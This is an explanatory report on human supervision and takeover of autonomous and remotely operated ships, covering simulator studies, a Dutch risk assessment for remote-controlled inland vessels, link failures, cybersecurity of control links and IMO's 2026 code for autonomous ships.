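According to Cheng and colleagues, the operators with three ferries in the NTNU experiment monitored 15 boats, compared with fewer than ten for the operators with one ferry. They also had to switch the main view between ferries and work out which one needed help. The experiment shows that these conditions together made takeovers worse, but it does not separate the effect of having more ferries from that of having more boats around them.

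An earlier European Union project, MUNIN, planned for each operator to watch six ships. In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) tested MUNIN's prototype shore centre with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. Over two days, the participants went through five scenarios: two engine faults, a ship that failed to give way, heavy weather, and a difficult approach to an anchorage.

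The operator had a dashboard for each ship, with nine panels that showed green, yellow or red flags. That made 54 flags, in addition to a sea chart, a weather chart and a navigation display. A red flag meant that a ship had a critical problem it could not solve, and the operator had to look through deeper layers of information to find out what it was.

One operator missed an alarm while concentrating on something else. Another participant said they would probably miss alarms that had no sound. Some alarms came late because the developers had set the thresholds badly, and sometimes no alarm came when one should have. The NTNU experiment could not have revealed these problems, because Cheng and colleagues made the takeover request visible and audible to participants and excluded missed alarms from the analysis.

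When a MUNIN operator needed help, he asked a supervisor, who called a captain or an engineer. The captain made the final decision. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could handle the situation and later admitted that he had called the captain late. There was no rule for when he had to call. The captain knew nothing about the situation at first and had to learn about it from the operator and the shared displays.

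This resembles the emergency calls to ships' masters in the Gdynia survey, where officers may also have waited too long. A captain in the same building can arrive sooner, but two people still have to understand the situation one after the other. Man and colleagues therefore describe the captain as the most vulnerable link in the team. A captain who joins at the first yellow flag would have more time, although six ships might produce too many yellow flags for the captain to respond to each one.

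The prototype was unfinished, the participants had about two hours to get to know it, and each scenario had one operator. The trials therefore cannot show how often shore operators miss an alarm or call for help too late. They were useful for finding problems that nobody had planned to measure.

The number of ships also affects how often two of them need help at the same time. Suppose each ship calls the operator at random times, once every 12 hours on average, and each call takes 15 minutes to deal with.

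| Ships per operator | Calls per week | Chance that another ship calls during a given call | Weekly calls during which another ship calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | None | None |
| 3 | 42 | About 4% | About 2 |
| 6 | 84 | About 10% | About 8 |

Going from three ships to six makes overlapping calls about five times as common, because there are more calls and more other ships that could interrupt each one. Real calls would also cluster because fog or a storm affects all the ships in an area, so the operator is most likely to get several calls at once when each of them is difficult. A second operator can take over one of the ships but starts with no knowledge of it, like the captain in the MUNIN trials.

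### What a screen leaves out

On board, an officer feels the ship roll and vibrate, hears the engine, and can look out in any direction. These sensations are part of ship sense, the feel for how a vessel is moving and what it will do next. An officer may notice from the motion alone that the ship is heeling more than usual in a turn, but an operator ashore can't, because their chair doesn't move.

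The participants in the MUNIN trials felt the lack of physical cues mainly when they wanted to check something. They could read that a ship had a problem but could not feel the waves or hear the engine, and they asked for cameras with sound. One said that things happened fast without any sense of urgency. Lynch argues in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that operators who lose physical cues become more dependent on the technology. They have fewer ways of finding out if the display is wrong.

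A remote monitoring system with good components can still give its operators a poor overall picture. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes trials in which six people supervised simulated cargo ships using a prototype built on a complete ship's bridge system. The researchers had assumed that the individual parts were reliable, but the operators were still limited by human perception.

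In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues had three people supervise a simulated 16.5-metre vessel that was following a planned route. The researchers then simulated a failure of the most important screen, which showed the view ahead, and the participants had to steer back to the route by hand. An eye-tracker recorded where the participants looked, and the researchers paused the simulation and asked them what information they needed.

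During the first part of the test, two of the three participants spent 92 and 72 percent of their time looking at the view ahead. The third spent 30 percent on it and divided the rest almost equally between the chart and the ship's instruments. After the first failure, all three looked at the chart more often. When asked how to stay safe if the view ahead did not come back, the participants said they would centre the rudder and stop.

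That is a sensible answer for a small vessel in open water, but it would be less safe for a ship that drifts towards a shoal when it stops. A chart with the ship's position is a poor substitute for the view ahead, which the participants relied on because they needed to know where other vessels were heading and whether there was fishing gear in the water.

Kawashima and colleagues adapted an established method of measuring situation awareness. The original method stops a simulation at random moments, asks participants what is happening, and checks their answers against the facts. The adapted version stops at planned moments and asks participants for their thoughts. This shows what operators look for but does not measure how accurately they understand the situation. The study also had only three participants, too few to show which way of looking works best.

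The tests also suggested some simple improvements. The simulator had no view behind the ship, the chart was too far from the operator, and the joystick gave so little physical feedback that a steering wheel might have been easier. Man and colleagues suggested alarms that show how a problem is developing, since a red flag looks the same whether the operator has ten minutes or one. They also proposed adding sound and vibration, and warned against simply copying a ship's bridge, because an officer on board can fill gaps in the displays by looking out the window and feeling the deck move.

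NTNU researchers have since built some of these ideas into a workstation called Prometheus. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, they developed it over seven design rounds to give operators a sense of being present on the vessel. It combines a panoramic view with directional sound and other sensory feedback. However, a sense of presence does not guarantee a successful takeover. Establishing whether these features help would require giving operators the same sudden encounter with and without them, then comparing how soon they act and how far they stay from the other vessel.

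Comparisons of this kind need common measures. *A Systematic Analysis of Measurement Methods for Human Factors in Remote Shipping* (2026) reviews how researchers compare remote operators' situation awareness with that of navigators on site, aiming to develop standard tests. The evidence is still thin. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) included only eight papers in its review of the move from ship to shore.

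### When the system gives bad advice

Operators in the NTNU experiment benefited from what Veitch and colleagues call a decision support system, but Cheng and colleagues describe the corresponding factor as a warning to take over. If the two are the same, the experiment mainly tested an alarm, which saves operators the time they would need to notice the danger.

The warning was either on or off, and no condition tested a false one. The experiment shows that people do better with a correct warning than without one, but not how they would react if they had come to rely on the warning and it failed to appear. An operator who has been warned before each of the last fifty dangerous encounters has good reason to treat silence as a sign of safety, and will be slow to react when the software overlooks a boat.

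In 2024, seven deck officers in a Norwegian bridge simulator each supervised an 80-metre container ship in eight situations taken from real traffic in a fjord. The system warned the officer of a conflict, displayed its planned manoeuvre on a chart, and carried it out after one to two minutes unless the officer intervened. Three experts independently assessed the plans. The right decision was to intervene in four of the situations and to leave the system alone in the other four.

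The officers did well in simple traffic and worse in complicated traffic, and they differed greatly from one another. One intervened in seven of the eight situations, catching every bad plan but also overriding three good ones. Another intervened only twice and must have let at least two bad plans go ahead. The first trusted the system too little and the second too much, although both had the same display and override.

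Needless interventions were sometimes dangerous. In one situation, five of the seven officers took control although the system's plan was acceptable. Two of them brought the ship too close to another vessel without noticing, and in interviews afterwards they still believed they had understood the situation. The officers' ratings of their own understanding of the system's reasoning also had no clear connection with how often they made the right decision.

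Half of the situations in the simulator called for intervention, which would be a very poor record for a real navigation system. Better software would produce fewer bad plans, and this changes the balance between correct and mistaken rejections. Suppose one plan in a hundred is bad, and an officer rejects 80 percent of the bad plans but also 20 percent of the good ones.

| Out of 1,000 plans | Officer intervenes | Officer lets the system act |
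|---|---|---|
| 10 bad plans | 8 | 2 |
| 990 good plans | 198 | 792 |

This officer would intervene needlessly about 25 times for every bad plan caught. Assuming each bad plan would have caused an accident, the needless interventions would cancel out the benefit if one in 25 of them also caused one. Officers would probably learn to intervene less often as they saw more good plans, so they would make fewer needless interventions but also miss more bad plans.

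Some of the needless interventions came from several officers who agreed with the planned manoeuvre and took control only to carry it out sooner. With a button to approve the plan and start it immediately, they would not have needed to take over the steering.

People can also trust the data behind the advice when that data is wrong. In a British training exercise on a simulated bridge, the ship's satellite position drifted 300 metres east every two minutes. Cadets and moderately experienced navigators took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the displayed position was 1.2 kilometres out. Laying the radar image over the chart would have revealed the error, because the two coastlines would not have matched. The most experienced mariners noticed almost immediately. Seafaring experience may therefore matter more for recognising false information than for moving a small ferry out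 of the way.

*A Remote Operator's Ship Collision Avoidance Performance Evaluation Model* (2025) evaluates remote operators in simulation training against an AI collision-avoidance system. This comparison can show which is better at avoiding other ships. However, an operator who supervises the software can still improve safety while making more mistakes than it does, provided the operator can recognize and correct the software's mistakes.

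The display in the Norwegian fjord experiment gave the officers little help with this, since it showed only the planned route. If it also marked the vessels that the software had taken into account, an operator who saw a fishing boat on the camera with no mark around it would know that the plan did not account for the boat, and would have a specific reason to take over.

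## Who holds control when crew and shore can both steer

A ship supervised from shore may also have a crew on board. According to *The Future of MASS* (2024), a report from IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation, major shipbuilders were not looking to build large crewless ships. Ships usually serve for 20 to 25 years and are hard to convert to crewless operation, so shipowners tend to automate some functions and keep seafarers aboard to take control when needed. IALA expected large ships that make their own decisions to be at least 20 years away from widespread use.

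An autonomous ship that crew and shore can both steer has three possible controllers: the crew, the operator ashore and the navigation software. Control can pass from any of them to either of the others, so there are six kinds of transfer.

### Three possible controllers

The rules for transferring control between crew and shore are still unclear, according to Zhang, Mu and colleagues (2025) in *Exploring the MASS-DoA2 control-switching mechanism*. They studied ships of IMO's Degree Two, which people operate remotely with seafarers on board, and which they think regulators and the industry are likely to accept. They wrote a questionnaire for captains and researchers based on a review of guidelines for autonomous ships from classification societies (organisations that set technical standards for ships and inspect them), the Chinese maritime authorities, the European Union and IMO.

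The review found 11 situations in which control should switch, and suggested who should take over in each and how. It also ranked the parties by priority. Zhang and colleagues propose a framework for switching control on this basis.

When an officer on the bridge and an operator ashore both try to steer, the ship needs a rule for whose orders to follow. A fixed priority order is easy to program and test, but the party it favors may not be the one who understands the situation best. If the crew always come first, an officer who has just woken up can take control from an operator who is halfway through avoiding a ferry. If the shore always comes first, an operator with a frozen camera picture can overrule someone looking out of the window.

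The survey can show which arrangements captains and researchers find sensible, but not whether those arrangements work in an emergency. Captains also have a stake in how much authority stays on board.

### A river freighter with nobody at the wheel

In the Netherlands, a few inland cargo vessels are allowed to sail under remote control as an experiment. Schipper and Hijdra (2025) assessed the risks in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that manages the main waterways. Their institute, MARIN, listed the tasks that would move ashore if the wheelhouse were empty and considered what would happen if each failed. Researchers watched remote operation in the port of Rotterdam, once from a vessel and once from the remote operations centre. They also consulted shipping companies, pilots, inspectors and a telecommunications specialist.

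They identified 11 areas of risk, including voyage planning, traffic, water depth and fire alarms. They consider one critical, the loss of every data connection while the wheelhouse is empty. The vessel would then continue with its engine running and its rudder where the operator last set it.

A small rudder angle is enough to make this dangerous. Suppose a vessel is travelling at 15 kilometres per hour and turning at 10 degrees per minute when the link fails. If v is its speed and ω its turn rate in radians per second, it leaves its original straight line by about

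½vωt²

after t seconds. It is 50 metres off the line after a minute and a half. After three minutes it has travelled 750 metres, turned 30 degrees and moved about 190 metres sideways, which on many rivers would put it on the bank.

Schipper and Hijdra would allow an empty wheelhouse only on a vessel that switches automatically to an autonomous fallback when the link to shore fails. The fallback must keep the vessel in a safe position or on a safe track for at least three minutes, so that the boatmaster (the captain of an inland vessel) has time to reach the wheelhouse, work out what is happening and take control. Until such a fallback exists and has been shown to work, they want a competent operator in the wheelhouse at all times.

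The three-minute figure is an assumption. It is close to the average emergency response time in the Gdynia survey of ships' masters. Some masters needed longer, but the walk to the wheelhouse is probably shorter on a river freighter.

The study also doesn't show how often all the connections fail. So few vessels sail under remote control that Schipper and Hijdra could only consider whether a failure was possible, and their operational data cover only seven hours of remote control. Showing with 95 percent confidence that total failures happen less than once in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without one. Seven hours of data would be too little to test a supplier's claim that its link is already that reliable, and a single failure could sink a small boat.

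Keeping a competent person in the wheelhouse removes much of the labour saving and gives that person a difficult job. Schipper and Hijdra expect the wheelhouse operator to maintain situation awareness at all times while someone else steers, but people who only watch tend to lose track of what is happening.

### Why remote control needs some autonomy first

Many inland vessels have a track pilot, which steers along a line the boatmaster has set on the chart. Schipper and Hijdra do not accept this as a fallback, because it cannot detect and avoid other vessels, bridges or locks. A vessel that can do all this for three minutes already has much of what it needs to navigate by itself. On this argument, remote control with an empty wheelhouse has to wait until a good part of autonomous navigation is in place, though it may look like an easier step on the way there.

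If the software is that capable, it could also steer during the rest of the voyage. Engineers describe a person who steers as *in the loop*, and a person who supervises a system that steers itself as *on the loop*. When the operator ashore is on the loop, the sensors, software and rudder are all on board. The operator watches and occasionally sends an order such as "pass behind the ferry", instead of constantly sending rudder angles.

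If the link fails, an on-the-loop ship can still steer itself, but no one is supervising it. It could hit a rowing boat that the software has overlooked, because the operator who might have noticed the boat can no longer intervene. While the link works, the operator has the usual problem of staying alert with little to do.

### Who may start and stop remote control

Schipper and Hijdra give the boatmaster and the operator ashore different rights. They assume the boatmaster remains responsible for the vessel as long as crew are on board, even when the boatmaster is away from the wheelhouse.

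| Decision | Who may take it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Start remote control | The boatmaster | People in the wheelhouse and ashore both have to act |
| End it normally | The operator ashore, the boatmaster or a competent wheelhouse operator | People in both places have to act |
| End it in an emergency | Whoever is in the wheelhouse | One press of an emergency button |
| Give up control at once from shore | The operator ashore, but only if the vessel has an autonomous fallback | The fallback steers until the boatmaster takes over |

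The boatmaster can refuse remote control by not starting the transfer. Any fault found in the checks beforehand also stops the transfer. Routine transfers require action both on board and ashore, which guards against an accidental transfer like the one on the *McCain*.

Without a fallback, a shore operator who runs into trouble must keep steering until someone in the wheelhouse presses the button to take over. The operator can call the boatmaster but can't give up control, because that could leave nobody steering.

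Schipper and Hijdra found no situation in which an emergency transfer from the wheelhouse to the shore would be useful. However, they assumed that both the boatmaster and the operator are fit, rested and free of other duties, which excludes a case where a transfer might be useful, that of a boatmaster who collapses alone at the wheel. The operator on shore would then need a way to take control without the boatmaster's cooperation, which would also make it possible to take control from a healthy boatmaster.

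They also recommend what to do when conditions get worse during remote control:

| Event | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Only one data channel is left | End remote control |
| Equipment that the operator ashore needs for navigation or steering fails | End remote control |
| The depth reading fails in darkness | End remote control |
| The depth reading fails in daylight | Consult the boatmaster about continuing |
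| Visibility becomes poor | Consult the boatmaster about continuing |
| The vessel may roll beyond its stability limits | Consult the boatmaster about continuing |

The rule for poor visibility conflicts with another of their recommendations, that a routine transfer should take place only when visibility is above 1,000 metres, on a straight stretch without traffic, bridges or locks. If the operator waits until the fog is thick before consulting the boatmaster, visibility will already be too low for a routine transfer. The operator and boatmaster would then have to break the procedure or continue under remote control in fog. Consulting the boatmaster when visibility falls to 2,000 metres, for example, would leave time for a routine transfer.

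### Controls that don't match

When control is transferred, the levers in the wheelhouse and ashore may be in different positions. If the new controller's lever is at full ahead while the engine is idling, the vessel will speed up as soon as control changes hands. The *McCain* turned when control passed to a console set to hard left rudder.

The Dutch procedure avoids the problem by making both sets of controls neutral. Before a routine transfer:

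1. The boatmaster and the operator test the data connection, the navigation equipment and the controls.
2. They compare the readings in the wheelhouse with those ashore, checking for errors and delays.
3. They choose a clear, straight stretch of water and post an extra lookout, since both of them will be busy.
4. They switch off the track pilot, set the main engines to zero thrust and bring the rudder or the turn rate close to zero.
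5. They transfer control.

The rudder has little effect without thrust, however, and the current carries the vessel along, which is another reason to choose an empty stretch of water.

Records from a 96-metre freighter on the Rhine show that control passed between ship and shore 14 times from September 2024 to March 2025. Schipper and Hijdra excluded six of these transfers as brief system tests. For the other eight, they examined the three minutes before and after the transfer for sudden changes in engine power or steering, which might mean the new controller had misunderstood the situation. They found no sign of an emergency.

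The eight trouble-free transfers of control do not prove that adequate transfer procedures work, despite the claim that they do. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31 percent. All eight were also planned, and they took place on one vessel using one supplier's procedures.

In an emergency, there is no time to set all the levers to zero before the crew takes over. Small motors could keep the levers in the wheelhouse in the same position as those ashore, so that the engine and rudder settings don't jump when control changes hands (a "bumpless transfer"). A cheaper method is to hold the engine and rudder at their present settings until the crew member moves each lever to match. But someone who needs to stop the vessel at once may pull the lever straight back to astern, and the system would have to accept this without waiting for a match.

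### Delay and limited bandwidth

The camera picture takes time to reach the shore, and the operator's order takes time to get back. If the total delay is two seconds, a vessel at 15 kilometres per hour travels about eight metres between an event and the first possible response to it.

Delay can also make an operator steer too much. The vessel does not seem to respond, so the operator adds more rudder, and by the time the effect appears on the screen the vessel is turning too fast. In a simple model, the operator sees a heading error ψ that is τ seconds old and orders a turn rate in proportion to it:

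dψ/dt = −kψ(t − τ).

The vessel returns to its course without overshooting if kτ is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37. If kτ exceeds π/2, the vessel swings wider each time. An operator who orders a turn of half a degree per second when the vessel is 10 degrees off course has a k of 0.05, and could tolerate a delay of about seven seconds before the vessel overshoots. The real limit is lower, because the model ignores the time the vessel needs to start turning.

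A steady delay of a second or two is manageable on an open stretch of river, but it matters more in a lock, where the operator has to correct quickly and has little room on either side. A changing delay is harder to get used to than a constant one. A frozen picture of an empty river looks the same as a live one, so the screen should show how old the image is. Comparing delays before the transfer won't reveal a delay that develops an hour later.

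Bandwidth, the amount of data the link can carry per second, determines how much the operator can see. Video uses far more of it than rudder orders or position reports. Schipper and Hijdra observed a system with three independent data channels, at least two of which had to be available. They suggest that any two channels together should carry everything, and that one alone should be able to carry the essentials (position, turn rate, speed, radar, and the engine and steering controls) for a short time.

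Losing the second channel is the signal to end remote control, even though the operator can still steer. The remaining channel allows time for an orderly transfer. If the operator carries on and that channel also fails, there will be no time for one.

Three channels help less if they can fail for the same reason. If each is down 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, all three are down one millionth of the time. But if a steep valley blocks all three for 0.1 percent of the voyage, total failure is about a thousand times more common, and a fourth channel with the same weakness would hardly change that. This is why Schipper and Hijdra want suppliers to check network coverage along every waterway they plan to use.

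### Screens that disagree

Before a transfer, the boatmaster and the operator can compare their readings to find any disagreement. During remote control, the operator has to notice a disagreement alone. A second screen helps only if its data come from a different source. Schipper and Hijdra describe two ways to give the operator an electronic chart: copy the vessel's own chart display to a screen ashore, or install a separate chart system there and send it the vessel's position and traffic data. A copy will repeat any error in the vessel's chart. A separate system could reveal that error, but both will show the wrong position if the vessel's satellite receiver is wrong.

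Some experts at MARIN's meeting argued that an operator who loses the cameras can navigate by radar, as boatmasters do in fog. Schipper and Hijdra disagree, because fog also changes the traffic. Only vessels navigating with radar may sail in it, so small boats that barely show up on radar should not be there. If the cameras fail on a sunny afternoon, those boats are still on the river, and many have neither a radio nor a transmitter that reports their position. The operator may also meet vessels passing starboard to starboard, which they can agree to do in clear weather by showing a blue sign with a flashing white light. In poor visibility, vessels must pass port to port.

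The crew can lack information too. Schipper and Hijdra found that when the operator ashore spoke over the vessel's radio, nobody in the wheelhouse could hear what was said. The operator might agree to pass an oncoming barge starboard to starboard, and the boatmaster might then take over and turn the other way. Playing the operator's messages in the wheelhouse would prevent this.

In shallow water, a boatmaster on board may feel the hull vibrate or see the wave behind the stern change. An operator ashore cannot feel the vibration or, at night, see the wave, so Schipper and Hijdra require a depth reading ashore.

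The shore operator also needs control of everything else the voyage requires. On many inland vessels, the masts and even the wheelhouse have to come down before a low bridge. If the operator cannot lower them or does not know their exact height, a crew member has to be in the wheelhouse for the passage, even if the remote steering works well.

### Keeping intruders out

A channel that lets an authorised operator take over a ship could let an intruder do the same. The ship therefore has to authenticate each order, which means checking that it comes from the person or system named as its sender. Cryptographic signatures can do this, and can also show whether anyone has altered the order on the way.

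A genuine order can be dangerous if someone records it and resends it later. If each order has a number and an expiry time, the ship can reject old copies. The ship must also check that the operator holds the control rights at that moment.

None of these checks helps if an intruder steals the operator's login or takes over a computer in the remote operations centre. The priority order then matters, because if the shore outranks the crew, so does the intruder. A physical emergency button in the wheelhouse protects against this if it disconnects the remote orders directly instead of sending a request to the same computer. The button needs no password because the person pressing it has to be on board, so a ship without a crew lacks this protection.

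Stronger security can also delay a legitimate takeover. An operator who has to find a security key and log in again may lose one of the three minutes available for taking over. Operators can avoid most of this delay by logging in at the start of the watch and having the ship check each order automatically from then on, but an unattended console then becomes a risk.

An intruder who can't send orders may still be able to jam the link, because encryption does not prevent jamming. The ship therefore needs the same fallback as for an ordinary loss of connection. That fallback should not depend entirely on satellite positioning, which an attacker may also be able to jam.

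### Fire and flooding with a small crew

Even when the operator ashore is steering, the crew may have to deal with a fire or a leak. Schipper and Hijdra want fire alarms and engine-room flooding alarms to sound ashore as well as on board, because the wheelhouse may be empty and the crew asleep.

The researchers think that remote control could eventually allow smaller or less qualified crews, but only for some tasks. A crew member with a little extra training could watch the depth sounder or warn the operator about bad weather. But someone who has to take over when the link fails needs to be able to navigate until the boatmaster arrives. They recommend studying a new qualification below that of boatmaster, since other crew members may lack the formal education for this work.

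Remote control can help in an emergency. If a fire breaks out in the engine room of a ship with two people on board, an operator on shore can keep steering while both of them fight it. But the fire may also burn through a cable that supplies the data link. The boatmaster is then needed both in the wheelhouse and at the fire, and the second crew member, whom Schipper and Hijdra want in the wheelhouse to help restore control, has to leave the fire too. A company that sets its crew size by considering one emergency at a time would miss this combination. Giving the link its own power supply and cables outside the engine room would make the double emergency less likely, and a third crew member would make it easier to survive.

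## The international code for autonomous ships

A ship's flag State, the country where it is registered, decides how many people the ship must carry and what they must be able to do. Until 2026, flag States had interim guidelines for trials of autonomous ships but no international code for their regular operation. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), work on a code began in 2018, when three IMO committees started to review the existing treaties. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July, and the final text is public.

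### A voluntary code based on goals

The Code is voluntary, so its provisions for ships and companies use "should" and bind no country. It covers cargo ships under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. The US Coast Guard gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, and IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships or government ships on non-commercial service, so it excludes the US Navy's uncrewed boats and the milliAmpere2 ferry.

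The Code applies to a cargo ship only if the ship has autonomous or remotely operated technology that supplements or replaces the crew's work, and the flag State considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient for it. Advanced automation alone does not bring a ship under the Code.

The first two parts of the Code are prescriptive and the third is goal-based, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A prescriptive rule might require an emergency button within half a metre of the helm. A goal-based rule describes the result and lets the designer choose how to achieve it. This suits a technology whose best designs nobody knows yet, but an inspector can't check compliance just by taking a measurement.

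The requirement for an override shows how the third part works:

- *Goal*: the ship navigates safely.
- *Functional requirement*: people can override the navigation system from the places where they can control navigation.
- *Expected performance*: the override is simple to operate, is independent of the systems it controls, and lets a person take control immediately.

A designer might propose a switch wired directly to the steering gear. The company would then agree on a test plan with the flag State and test the switch while the navigation software was running, frozen, or sending conflicting commands. Simulations can help, but IMO does not accept them as a substitute for full-scale tests.

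The designer has some freedom in how to make the override simple, independent and immediate, but must normally provide all three. Existing IMO rules can cover part of a design, and the rest must meet the expected performance. The flag State may agree to waive chapters of the third part, depending on the ship's functions.

Passing such a test would not guarantee a successful takeover. The *McCain*'s emergency override button was easy to press, but the helmsman did not press it because he misunderstood what it did.

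### The master, on board or ashore

Under the Code, every autonomous ship has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times and should have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

IMO allows the master to work ashore only if there are no crew or other people on board. An operator ashore may still steer a ship with people on board and share the watches with its crew, as long as the lines of authority are clear. The Code does not specify who has priority when the crew and the operator ashore disagree about the steering.

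When command passes to a master ashore, for example after a crew takes a ship out of harbour and leaves by boat, the new master should have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship before assuming responsibility. Remote operators should have the same opportunity before they take over a watch.

IMO also asks that crew and remote operators always be able and prepared to take over from the software, with "ample time" and sufficient information. In a section headed "Controllability", it adds that the software should give people accurate information, let them check its behaviour, and let them take over quickly enough to minimise risk and disruption. This resembles ISO/IEC's two conditions, that a system show its state and carry out instructions, but adds a time requirement.

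IMO does not say how many minutes are ample. The masters in the Gdynia survey needed about three minutes in an emergency and up to ten, while some operators in the NTNU experiment had only 20 seconds. A flag State could reasonably refuse a ship that gave its operators 20 seconds, but it would have to set the limit itself.

### When the ship leaves its limits

The owner describes the ship in a *concept of operations*, the basic document for its approval. It includes the *operational envelope*, the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely. The envelope might set limits on wind, visibility, the area of operation or the number of ships within six nautical miles. Each autonomous or remotely operated system also has its own limits, which IMO calls its *operational design domain*.

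The limits can differ between modes of operation. For each phase of the voyage, the owner lists which functions are autonomous or remote, who or what performs and supervises them, and from where. The document also contains the criteria and procedures for changing mode.

| Condition | What has happened | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | The voyage continues |
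| Degraded state | Something has deviated from normal, but the ship is still within its envelope | The voyage can continue with reduced capability |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope | The ship carries out a response planned in advance |
| Beyond the fallback state | The planned fallback no longer covers the situation | A contingency plan begins |

If fog blocks the cameras' view, for example, the ship may be able to continue by radar. The camera system is then outside its own limits, but the ship is only in a degraded state. If the ship's envelope requires working cameras, however, the ship has to enter a fallback state.

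IMO does not prescribe particular fallback states. They might include stopping, anchoring or following a safe track. Designers must assess the risks, plan how the ship will enter and leave a fallback state, and make the response testable. The ship may need several independent fallback states, since no single response is safe everywhere.

The Code's chapter on system design uses "fallback state" inconsistently, applying it to a system that continues at reduced performance, which elsewhere in the Code would be a degraded state. The difference matters because a ship in a degraded state may be able to finish its voyage normally, while a ship in a fallback state has already left the conditions for which the flag State approved normal operation.

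### The remote operations centre and its alarms

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by a classification society, explains that the ships' flag States certify the centre. A centre in Norway that operates ten ships registered in three other countries needs ten certificates from those countries and none from Norway.

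Each certificate comes with a record of the centre's limits and its communications equipment. Surveyors test the centre together with the ship, then return for regular surveys. If a flag State withdraws one certificate, it should also review the other certificates it has issued for the centre.

A centre also needs a document for each ship that sets the minimum staffing. If it operates several ships, every flag State concerned must approve its overall plan for watches and other tasks. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. Flag States can therefore consider simultaneous calls for help, but IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator or per master.

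When control moves between the centre and the ship, only one of them may have it at a time, and it should not be lost during the transfer. Displays in both places must show clearly which one has control. Such displays would have addressed the *McCain* crew's main problem, since they did not know which console controlled the steering.

The Code also covers alarms:

- There should be only one alert for each situation, if practicable.
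- The alert should help the operator understand the consequences and choose an action.
- Only the station responsible for the task should be able to acknowledge or silence the alert.
- A station that monitors several ships should sort alerts by ship and be able to pass one ship's alerts to another station.
- The master should receive alerts at all times.

These rules address several problems seen in the MUNIN trials, where operators faced 54 coloured flags and sometimes missed alarms. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the danger is over. A centre that assigns all its staff to routine monitoring could not spare dedicated operators for long without leaving other ships unattended.

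### A lost link during a crossing

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship is 4 nautical miles away to the north-east, heading west at the same speed. They are approaching each other at about 17 knots and will collide in 14 minutes. The other ship is on the uncrewed ship's starboard side, so the uncrewed ship has to keep out of the way. An operator ashore is about to order a turn to starboard when every data link fails.

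If the link fails, the master ashore can no longer see what the ship is doing or give it orders, but is still responsible for it, as IMO makes no exception for a failed link. This responsibility covers command and the safe operation of the ship. Other treaties and national law determine who pays for damage and whether anyone has committed a crime. A court might well consider what the master did beforehand, such as allowing the ship into heavy traffic with its second link already broken.

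The operator and the company may also be held responsible for their part. The company's safety procedures should include plans for emergencies and ways to keep the ship's functions safe when something fails. During the negotiations, one country wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, possibly including strict liability, which means paying for damage regardless of fault, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability.

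If the ship's operational envelope allows the software to navigate without a link, the ship is in a degraded state and can continue. Otherwise it has to enter a fallback state, which its engines and electrical systems must be able to support without the link.

In both cases, the collision regulations still apply. The ship could turn to starboard and pass behind the other vessel. It could also stop, because the crossing point is more than 5 kilometres away and the ship would need about 950 metres at the braking rate used earlier. But it could not hold its last course and speed.

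The same fallback could cause a collision if the roles were reversed. Suppose the other ship has to give way and plans to pass half a nautical mile behind the uncrewed ship in five minutes. The uncrewed ship should hold its course and speed, but it loses its link and brakes. After five minutes it has almost stopped, about 900 metres behind where the other crew expected it to be and almost exactly in the other ship's path.

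A safe fallback must therefore depend on the traffic, and the software must be able to work out which ship should give way. IMO asks that a ship have another safe means of operation if its remote navigation system fails. With no crew and no link, this can only be onboard equipment. The Dutch study of remotely controlled river freighters reached a similar conclusion, but it could assume that a boatmaster would arrive after three minutes.

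The ship is supposed to notify the operators when it enters a fallback state, but its message cannot reach them if the link is lost. The centre therefore has to treat a loss of contact as an alarm. If the centre's other communications still work, the operators may be able to warn the other vessel through a coast station. The Code does not provide a special light or sound signal for a lost link, so without a warning the other crew may not know that anything is wrong.

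The master should also approve any change to the ship's voyage plan before the software uses it. A short turn to avoid traffic can fall within the deviation the plan already allows. But if the ship has to head for an anchorage that is not in the plan while the link is down, nobody can approve the new route. The master therefore needs to approve possible emergency routes before the voyage.

The flag State has to settle much of this when it approves the ship:

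| Question | What IMO asks for | What the flag State has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| When has the link failed? | Monitoring of the connection against stated requirements | How much delay or data loss is too much |
| What should the ship do? | A fallback state planned in advance | Which fallback states are acceptable in which traffic |
| How long must the ship manage alone? | The ability to stay safely in the fallback state and eventually recover | Whether this means minutes, hours or days |
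| How safe must the ship be? | The level of safety expected of a conventional ship | What evidence is good enough |

Two flag States could therefore approve very different ships. One might require software that can avoid traffic for a whole day, while another might accept a ship that stops and waits, on the grounds that its route is usually empty.

### Can a master ashore do the job?

Some of a master's duties come from treaties whose drafters expected the master to be on the ship. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires every ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers but does not say where they must be. The international watchkeeping convention requires the officer in charge of the watch to be physically on the bridge or in a directly associated place, such as the chartroom.

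IMO's Code lets a flag State treat the remote operations centre as a place directly associated with the bridge. According to IMO, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this yet, and that the Code should not change existing mandatory requirements. The working group kept the provision but let each flag State decide whether to use it.

The objection has some merit, because a chartroom is usually a few steps from the wheel and a voluntary code cannot amend a treaty. Other countries may reject this reading when the ship enters their ports. But the watchkeeping rule exists so that the officer can see what is happening and act, and a good centre might allow this better than a chartroom without windows. The delegation wanted to find out first whether it does so on real voyages.

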